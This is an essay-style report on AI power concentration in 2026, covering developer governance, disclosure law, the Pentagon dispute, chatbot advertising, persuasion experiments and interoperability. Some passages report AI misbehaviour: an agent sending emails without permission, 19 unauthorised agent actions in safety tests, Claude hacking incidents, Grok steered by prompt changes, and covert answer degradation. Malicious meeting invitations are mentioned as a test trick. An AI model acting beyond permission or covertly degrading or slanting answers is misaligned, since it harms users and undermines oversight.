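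Several firms are therefore safer than one only if they are independent and able to check one another. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that rulers have long divided their armies so that no commander could overthrow them, but argues that dividing AI systems in a similar way helps only if no single group can block every way of regaining control. Suppose a government can shut down rogue military AI through any of three companies. If all three run their shutdown systems in the same cloud provider's data centres, that provider can block all three.

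The leading developers meet these conditions only in part. They are close enough in capability for one to understand another's models, and they don't all rely on the same cloud provider. But Google invests in Anthropic and rents it chips while competing with it. Checking a rival also requires access to its unreleased models, which competitors have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

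## 2026: Who can hold a frontier developer to account?

If rivals can only partly check one another, someone else has to hold them to account. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted companies like his own among the dangers. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people in a data centre, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, all controlled by a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor". He worried more about governments, because a company lacks a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. But AI companies train the best models and know most about using them. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, could restrain them.

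Anthropic is the easiest developer to check for this problem, because it had to describe its control structure in detail when it filed to sell shares in October 2026.

### Owners and boards

Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all, but the buyers got almost no control. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide. The ordinary shares together have the other 49.9 percent, which is not enough to change the result of a yes-or-no vote. Anthropic warned investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

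The financial stake of Anthropic's seven founders is much smaller than their voting power. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Together, the founders own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes and can do so without losing the controlling vote. It lapses only after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their holding company.

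The main counterweight is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company's success. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, describes how the board's seven seats are divided:

- The trust elects three directors.
- The other shareholders elect three, which in practice means that the founders do.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee must consent before that director can join or leave, and Ortutay expects the founders to control the committee.

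Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, credits the trust with four of seven seats, but in a serious conflict the trustees could count on only three votes. If they wanted to replace the chief executive and the founders objected, they would need a fourth vote from a director whom the founders had accepted and whom the trustees couldn't remove alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

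The trust might still do its job well. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, who has little obvious reason to do what the founders want. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

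OpenAI is formally subject to stronger outside control. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept its power over the company's directors, and its safety committee can block a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation owns 26 percent of the business. The chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe to release.

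At the other large developers, founders have control, with no comparable body above them. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as Google's two founders do at its parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. Control by a few insiders is common among technology companies in general. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's trust is at least an attempt to limit such control.

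Some of Anthropic's owners are also its suppliers. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment and has offered to finance some of its payments, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Google, already a supplier and competitor, bought about $10 billion and has agreed to provide another $10 billion in financing under certain conditions. Google and Amazon hold shares without votes, but a company that controls a developer's computing can influence it without them. None of these suppliers has an obvious reason to want Anthropic to grow more slowly.

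Anthropic will have to reveal more as a public company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that investors' questions could be as powerful a check as the formal structure. But investors mostly ask about risks to their money. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

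### Staff

Frontier developers depend on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, so a staff revolt is a serious threat. In the clearest example so far, a revolt helped protect a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 because it thought he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, OpenAI agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to fire him, but it couldn't run the company without the people who wanted him back. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety.

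Employees can also warn outsiders, if their contracts allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic have used exit agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising them. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic concealed its clauses and gave them up only after the public criticised OpenAI for the same practice. The writer is a hostile critic, but the episode suggests that a scandal at one company can improve conduct at another.

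A company can try to explain away even a public resignation. In September 2026, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill everyone. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei instead talked about Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately.

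### Who may use the best models

Customers can punish a developer by leaving, but only for things they notice. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Users can't tell when a slightly worse answer is deliberate, so this check worked only because the policy became public.

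Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) that the reversal didn't settle the matter, because the real fault was Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make. He wrote that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may do. Universities that produced much of the science behind AI can hardly get access to the best systems.

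There is a strong safety reason for restricting access, and Konwinski accepts it. If everyone gets a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software on the same day, attackers can start looking for flaws at the same time as the people who must repair them. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to find and repair all of them and then persuade millions of users to install the updates. A head start of a few weeks could prevent a great deal of harm. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it let selected organisations use Mythos first.

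Biology is harder still, because nobody can send out an update to make people immune to a new disease. Amodei wrote in an October letter that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models could help people with dangerous biological work, and had blocked possible attempts to use them for weapons. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the letter and agrees that such safeguards, like the delay of Mythos, cost the company a lot.

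Konwinski's remedy is a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, with enough computing for independent scientists to work near the frontier. He models it on the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open when telephone and computer companies had strong incentives to close them. The commons would give researchers an alternative to joining a secretive laboratory, though he concedes that it couldn't match the largest developers' budgets. It would do less about dangerous models, because if it built one as good at hacking as Mythos, its managers would also have to decide who could use it.

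A company can restrict a dangerous model without making the final decision on who gets access. It could publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let an independent body hear appeals. A hospital that was refused early access to a tool for securing its computers could then argue that it was as vulnerable as a bank that was given access. Without such a body, hospitals would still depend on a private company's judgement, even if Anthropic were better run and made better choices. The same would be true of any rival with an equally capable model.

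### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't demand reasons for decisions they don't know about. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, one point each. These cover how a developer builds a model, what the model can do and what happens once people use it, including the sources of the training data and the amount of computing. The five largest American developers of frontier models scored as follows:

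| Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 14 |

The average for all 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Part of the fall is probably because the researchers made the test harder by adding new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. IBM scored 95, so a company can answer these questions if it chooses to, although IBM is not competing at the frontier and has fewer valuable secrets to protect. The index measures only how much a company reveals, so a developer could score well by describing bad practices in detail.

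Anthropic discloses more than its rivals here, but none of the five reached half of the available points. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers reveal enough to avoid embarrassment and have little reason to do better. New leadership at any one of them would probably not change that incentive, so the remedy has to come from law.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most relevant American example. It requires large frontier developers to:

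- publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days;
- send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers.

The duty to report on internal use matters most for exclusive access, but those summaries go to officials rather than the public. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised about 93,000 times that amount from the public in November.

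SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below that threshold, including some at the frontier. If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, a developer could release some of the most capable models without having to publish a report on them. Anthropic publishes long reports anyway, but a less forthcoming company could use the same gap to avoid doing so. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for extra safety duties ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. It also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

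Companies also help write the rules. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. In October 2026, however, someone leaked a federal bill that the company had drafted. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that it would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill had some strong provisions but was not clearly better than no law at all, given how much state law it would override. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this unconvincing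 because a company that circulates a bill is normally asking for what is in it.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

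More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and, more surprisingly, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Some signatories had commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded another, xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, the main home of the open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. These interests don't make the charges wrong, but rivals can be eager critics.

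The charge about weakened pledges is well founded. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' complaint that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set itself for developing more capable models. Amodei had defended the change in October, when Calvin made many of the same criticisms, saying the company needed flexibility. He also accepted that it had made mistakes and agreed that it could have better handled the leaked bill and a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked people. Anthropic had later walked the letter back.

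Amodei's broader answer was that Anthropic aims for a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for others by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works far better if that company is at the frontier. A firm that nobody regards as a serious competitor will have trouble setting an industry's standards, so the argument has some merit. But it also gives Anthropic a safety reason to stay in front whatever happens, and it is hard to think of a result that would count against it.

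The main objection to singling out one company is in the statement's own preamble, which says that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing to build superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to those rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI, and that it would not slow down alone. Closing Anthropic would remove one competitor and leave the others with the same incentive to race. This matches the 2013 race model, in which a team that takes more care than its rivals mainly improves the rivals' chance of winning.

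Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, doesn't think the race excuses anyone. He is unsure whether it's right to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than others, but he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. On this view, a developer that blames the race should be judged by how hard it tries to end it, so the companies' attempt at a pacing agreement is a fairer test than their slogans.

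Anthropic is responsible for silently downgrading answers, for the misleading letter and for conduct that fell short of its reputation. Better management could have prevented all three. Its competitors also disclose little, are controlled by insiders and face pressure to keep up, and these problems are often worse there. A customer who left Anthropic for SpaceXAI because of the statement would be moving to a company that scored 14 for transparency.

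### The Pentagon and the courts

Governments have more power over developers than anyone else, and the US government used it against Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, counts the dispute among the company's costly stands.

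In late February 2026, within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But it allowed all lawful uses, and its limits relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. Anthropic's refusal may have influenced those terms, but it did not stop the military from getting a capable model.

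A developer's refusal to do a job for a government is more effective when there are few developers than it would be in a crowded market. If five companies could do the job, and each independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). With fifty companies, the chance would be practically zero. But companies don't decide independently. A government that punishes the first one to refuse gives the other four a reason to agree, and it can pressure five companies much more easily than fifty.

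Court rulings have so far been mixed. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

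A general would easily understand the majority's reasoning, because no army wants a supplier that can alter its equipment in the middle of a war. Voters also did not elect Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself. But a supplier's ability to refuse is one of the few obstacles to a government that wants to use AI against its own citizens. An elected legislature could decide what the military may do with AI, so that Amodei and the Pentagon would not have to settle it in a contract.

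Private lawsuits are a slower check. Musk's case against OpenAI ended without a ruling on the company's conduct. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies face new lawsuits over losing control of their systems. Such cases can force a company to hand over internal documents, and a large award of damages would change what every developer regards as an acceptable risk. But a court can usually act only after somebody has been harmed, so lawsuits offer little protection against irreversible harm.

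## 2026: How the concern differs between platforms and model developers, and where they merge

Data platforms and frontier developers can both do harm that no court can reverse. If a platform leaks someone's private messages, nobody can make strangers forget them. If a developer's model helps thieves empty a bank, it is little comfort that rivals will match the model within months. In most other respects the two kinds of firm are dangerous in different ways:

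| | Data platform | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Knows what users do and chooses what they see | Has a model that can work, argue or act |
| What keeps people from leaving | Habit, defaults, friends on the same network | Software and stored memory tied to one model |
| Who suffers | Mostly users, and businesses that reach customers through the platform | Potentially anyone, including people who never used the model |
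| Typical misuse | Spying on people or steering them | Hacking, designing weapons, replacing people who would refuse an order |
| Speed of harm | Usually years, though data can leak in a day | Possibly days, though job losses would take years |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall copied data | A lead may expire in months, but its effects may last |
| Remedy that fits | Privacy law, rules on defaults | Tests before release, audits, wider access |

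### Knowing people and acting on the world

Google can infer from a man's searches that he is considering divorce, and it decides which lawyer he sees first. An AI model can write the divorce petition, try to talk him out of it, or do the work of the lawyer's assistant. The platform's power depends on having him as a user, while a model can also affect people who have never used it, such as the lawyer's assistant, who could lose her job.

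This affects how well people can protect themselves by leaving. Someone who quits Facebook escapes its news feed, but her friends can still upload her phone number. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still be attacked with one.

Businesses can change models fairly easily, as the shifts in market share since 2023 show. It may be harder for a person whose assistant has spent three years learning her allergies, her boss's dislike of long emails and the way she pays her bills. A rival could be just as capable and still be worse for her at first. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a forum of British regulators, warns that lock-in to suppliers of AI agents "could be significant". (An agent is a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions.)

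Platforms tend to do their damage slowly, because they have to gather users first and each nudge to a user's behavior is small. A model that finds flaws in common software could do great damage in the week of its release. Some harms from AI, such as gradual disempowerment, would also be slow.

Data also loses its value more slowly than a model does. A diagnosis in a stolen message is still true ten years later, and a certificate of deletion doesn't prove that no copy is left. By contrast, open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. But four months might be enough for someone to do something irreversible, and a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't recall the copies either.

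The remedies differ for the same reasons. Selling Instagram would not make Meta's AI models safer, and testing how well a model can hack does not reduce the risk from a company holding ten years of location records. A company that both runs a platform and develops models needs both kinds of remedy, and there are more such companies every year.

### ChatGPT starts selling advertisements

OpenAI began as a developer with hardly any users, but it now has most of what makes a data platform. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). People on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, may see them. Someone who asks for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit below the answer.

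ChatGPT's advertising system chooses an advertisement based on its relevance to the conversation and the advertiser's bid. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI asks users to opt in before personalised advertising begins. The company did not offer it at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

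OpenAI's advertising business reached annualized revenue of $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was open to advertisers in 89 countries. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so the advertising revenue comes to less than a dollar per user per year. It is also only about 2 percent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. Advertising doesn't yet pay for frontier AI development, but OpenAI has started the same loop of users, advertisers and revenue that the court described at Google.

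OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers never see conversations, and that ads will not appear near topics such as health or politics. It also bans political advertising. People on the free plan can remove ads if they accept fewer messages a day. These terms are better than those most platforms started with. But outsiders would have trouble checking whether a commercial interest had affected an answer, and OpenAI could change the terms.

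Answers and advertisements are also getting harder to tell apart. In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Someone who has just received disinterested advice about mattresses could then end up talking to a mattress seller's agent in the same app.

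### Google and Meta connect AI to what they already know

Google and Meta started with the users and the data. In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which connects its Gemini assistant to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, stresses that users must turn it on and can choose which apps to connect. Gemini could already look things up in these apps, but Fortune (2026) explains that it can now combine what it finds in several of them, for instance to get a licence plate number from an old photograph. A start-up with an equally good model would not have the user's photos or emails.

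Meta uses conversations with its AI to choose what else people see. Since 16 December 2025, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may get recommendations for hiking groups and advertisements for boots (Meta, 2025). The assistant had more than a billion monthly users at the time. Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, health, politics and some other sensitive subjects to target advertisements. Users can adjust their advertising preferences but cannot opt out of this use of their chats (TechRadar, *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*). *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) found that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user. So a person who never talks to Meta AI may still appear in its records because a friend asked it for advice about her.

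In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. It works through its own app or WhatsApp and was available only in the United States at launch, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. For advertising purposes, Meta therefore treats a chat about hiking boots differently depending on which of its assistants the user chose, and many people probably won't know the difference.

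### From distribution to political power

The Open Markets Institute, the anti-monopoly group, published a report in November 2026 called *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*. It warns that a few companies could come to dominate personal agents. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, summarises the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A few companies already own the phones, browsers, mail services and shops that an agent needs to work with.
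2. They can put their own agents in front of users and connect them to data that rivals can't reach.
3. People come to do most things through one agent instead of dozens of apps and websites.
4. The company behind the agent can then influence what they buy and which news they see, and can charge businesses for access to them.
5. If people also depend on the agent for banking or public services, the company could threaten to withhold those services for political ends.

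The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Open Markets counted 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that the companies' assistants draw on or that steer users towards the companies' own services. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026. But a count of products shows only that a company has an opportunity, and is little evidence of whether users will stay. The last step is a forecast, and there is no known example yet of a company using an agent in this way.

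Colville accepts that the risks are lower where users can easily change agents, since a company that treats people badly will lose them. Critics of the comparison with older platforms put more weight on this. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) sees no reason to assume that AI will develop as earlier digital technologies did, though it accepts that computing power, data and skilled staff are hard to get. ChatGPT's history supports that view, because OpenAI started without its own phone, browser or search engine and still won more than a billion users. Agents could even make switching easier by doing tedious jobs for their users, such as moving files and cancelling subscriptions, unless the old provider blocked them.

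Newcomers can win and still leave the market concentrated. In July 2026 France's competition authority warned that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the AI agent sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). Even if the three were exactly equal, with 28 percent each, they alone would contribute

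3 × 28² ≈ 2,350

points to the HHI, already well above the US threshold of 1,800, and any other split would give more. Two of those three companies did not exist twelve years ago. The authority's opinion is advisory and accuses nobody of breaking the law, as PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* notes, but it describes how competing chatbots could turn into a gateway that everyone has to use.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that agents offer a real chance to displace today's platforms, but that this could keep the structure of the platform economy and change only who is at the top. That change would matter a great deal to Google's shareholders, while a shopkeeper who has to pay a commission to be recommended would mostly care how large the commission is.

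### How well chatbots persuade people

The political part of the warning depends partly on whether chatbots can change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this so far. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults, who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues for about nine minutes on average. In the treatment groups, the model had instructions to move the person towards a particular position. The researchers then compared people's agreement with that position, on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

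A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by almost 12 points on average, and xAI's Grok 3 moved them by about 9. Conversation moved people more than reading a 200-word message from the same model did, and for GPT-4o the difference was 41 percent. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The team also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
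|---|---|
| Training the model with ten times as much computing | 1.6 points |
| Telling it to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 points |
| Giving it personal information about the listener | 0.4 points |

The last figure is evidence against the idea that a platform's data would make a chatbot's propaganda irresistible. The difference between two versions of the same model was about eight times as large as the gain from personal information. But that information consisted of things like people's age, party and initial opinions, and nobody has shown how persuasive a model could be with ten years of someone's email.

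Exclusive control of the best model doesn't seem to matter much for persuasion either. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model choose among draft replies, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, making it as persuasive as the older and far larger GPT-4o. A fringe party could probably afford such a model, but getting millions of people to talk to it for nine minutes would be much easier for a company whose assistant they already use every day. So the scarce resource for persuasion is distribution, which is mostly what the platforms have.

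The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company that trained its assistant to persuade people might therefore spread falsehoods without choosing any of them.

These effects are much larger than the 0.39 points by which Facebook's reminder raised turnout in 2010, but they aren't comparable because the reminder changed whether people voted, while the chatbots changed how people rated a statement just after a paid conversation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in three countries in which short conversations with AI changed which candidates people preferred, with part of the effect lasting more than a month. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with human campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds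 and found no evidence that the chatbot persuaded people better. Campaigns have had such videos for decades, and people can usually tell that the videos are meant to persuade them, but they may not suspect this of an assistant that also helps with tasks like their tax return.

### Grok and X

Elon Musk's xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, so the same owner controlled a large platform and the chatbot that answers questions on it. Users can tag the chatbot, Grok, in a public conversation, and other readers see its reply.

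In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted, when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and afterwards began publishing those instructions. In July Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions that had been active for 16 hours, including one that encouraged Grok not to worry about offending people. That month, users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed its instructions again.

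None of this proves that Musk ordered the changes, and there is no evidence that they affected an election. But they do show that a few sentences of instructions can change what a chatbot tells everyone who asks, whereas steering people through a news feed means adjusting a complicated ranking system. X's users caught these changes within hours or days because the results were so strange. If Grok had started to favor one party slightly on tax policy, they might never have noticed. Publishing the instructions helps, but an owner could get a similar result through training, which the published instructions would not reveal.

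A more careful xAI would probably have avoided both scandals, so they were partly a single-company risk. But any new owner of X and Grok would have the same power over them, and the founders who control Meta and Google have similar power over far more people. If the owners of the three companies disagreed about politics, they might partly offset each other, but that would not help someone who uses only one assistant.

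### Rules on defaults

The Bing experiment suggests that, for search, defaults matter far more than access to a leader's data. Defaults may matter even more for agents, because people who have connected their mail, calendar and bank to one agent have to reconnect them to try another. The US ruling against Google already partly covers this, since its ban on exclusive contracts includes the company's AI assistant.

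In Europe the main tool is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish two dangers. The owner of an operating system might shut out rival agents, or a powerful agent might itself become a gatekeeper and steer its users' purchases. A rule that opens phones to ChatGPT addresses the first danger but could eventually make the second worse.

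*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* recommends that the DMA's duty to share search data, and its ban on gatekeepers forcing businesses to use certain of their services, also apply to virtual assistants. Judging by the Bing results, the data sharing may achieve less than its supporters hope. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* reports that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the DMA to generative AI services, and calls for neutrality rules instead. Under such rules, a developer that sells its model to a small email company and also runs its own email product could not give the small company worse terms.

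### Opening phones to rival assistants

The most advanced experiment with interoperability (making one company's products work with another's) is also European. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services access to 11 Android features that its own services use. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, explains that six, including access to the microphone, camera and screen, must be open to any app without certification. For the other five, such as operating apps by simulated taps, Google may require certification from itself or an approved independent body. Google has appealed, but draft terms are due on 1 February 2027.

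An assistant that can rearrange a meeting has to read the email about it. Opening the phone to rival assistants therefore gives users more choice but also lets another company see their private information. Bologa notes that a rival might collect less data than Google does, which could improve privacy. But an assistant with access to 300,000 mailboxes could also read messages from millions of people who never agreed to it, just as the Cambridge Analytica quiz exposed data about its users' friends.

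Agents also make mistakes with the access they have. Bologa cites a researcher whose ChatGPT sent emails without explicit permission after being told only to "continue". He also cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, though the testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so an ordinary assistant should do better. Bologa proposes testing every assistant, including Google's own, with tricks such as a malicious meeting invitation. This seems right, because it would stop Google from using security as an excuse to exclude rivals while still letting it raise real problems.

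### Taking the data along

Data portability lets people move their data between providers. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, want platforms such as Gmail, Facebook and Slack to let authorised AI apps read users' data and write to their accounts, so that a rival's agent could send an email as well as find one. Permanent access would be more useful than a one-time download, since a calendar downloaded last month doesn't help to plan next week.

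Data portability is a good remedy for the lock-in that an assistant's memory creates. If the woman with the allergies could transfer everything her assistant had learned about her, a rival could serve her properly from the first day. But two companies would then know about her health, so portability doesn't reduce surveillance unless the old provider also has to delete its copy. Even then, deletion doesn't remove what a model has already learned from her conversations in training.

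### Bargaining over data together

One person who refuses to share data has no influence on a company with a billion users. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people negotiate in groups, much as workers do through unions. They argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero. The people who produce it, such as journalists and scientists, then earn little, and most of its value goes to whoever can collect and exploit it at scale. AI makes this worse because it extracts value from public information so efficiently.

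Under the proposal, an organisation representing many journalists, scientists or chatbot users would negotiate with AI companies over payment, limits on use and reporting duties. Governments would have to assure such groups that they would not be breaking antitrust law, which normally forbids sellers from agreeing on terms. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given the companies' political influence. They also doubt that open-weight models would be enough, since profiting from them takes capital.

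A group's bargaining power depends on what a company loses if the group walks out. Suppose chatbots learn from conversations as Bing learns from searches. If half of all users withheld their data, the company would lose only one doubling of its data, which in Bing's case is worth about half a percentage point in clicks. Organising half a billion people for that would take a lot of work. A few thousand specialists with records that exist nowhere else, such as the results of failed drug trials, could ask for much more.

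High prices for data could also protect the largest developers, because OpenAI can afford to pay every publisher and a university cannot. The groups could avoid this by charging in proportion to revenue. They could also bargain for non-monetary terms, such as a ban on using conversations for political advertising, which most users might value more than their share of the payment.

### A duty to the user

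Neither payment nor portability ensures that an agent acts in its user's interest. Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, argues that the law should either require agents to work for their users or make sure people know when an agent is working for a company. Suppose an agent books a $180 hotel room instead of an equally good $150 one because the more expensive hotel pays a commission. A lawyer or trustee who did something similar with a client's money could be sued.

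The duty would apply however many companies sold agents, so it would be useful even if the market stayed concentrated. A breach would be hard to prove from a single booking, because an odd choice of hotel could be an honest mistake. Regulators could send thousands of identical requests from test accounts and change only which hotel pays the commission, much as researchers measured Google's influence by rearranging its search results. The company would find it much harder to explain a pattern across thousands of bookings as a mistake.

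## July to December 2026: When the leading developers agree to slow down

In the second half of 2026, several leading firms proposed a pacing agreement, an understanding among frontier developers to slow the development or release of more capable models. The agreement would reduce competition between them in one respect, whereas many remedies for concentration, such as opening phones and limiting default deals, aim to increase it.

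### From a staff petition to the White House

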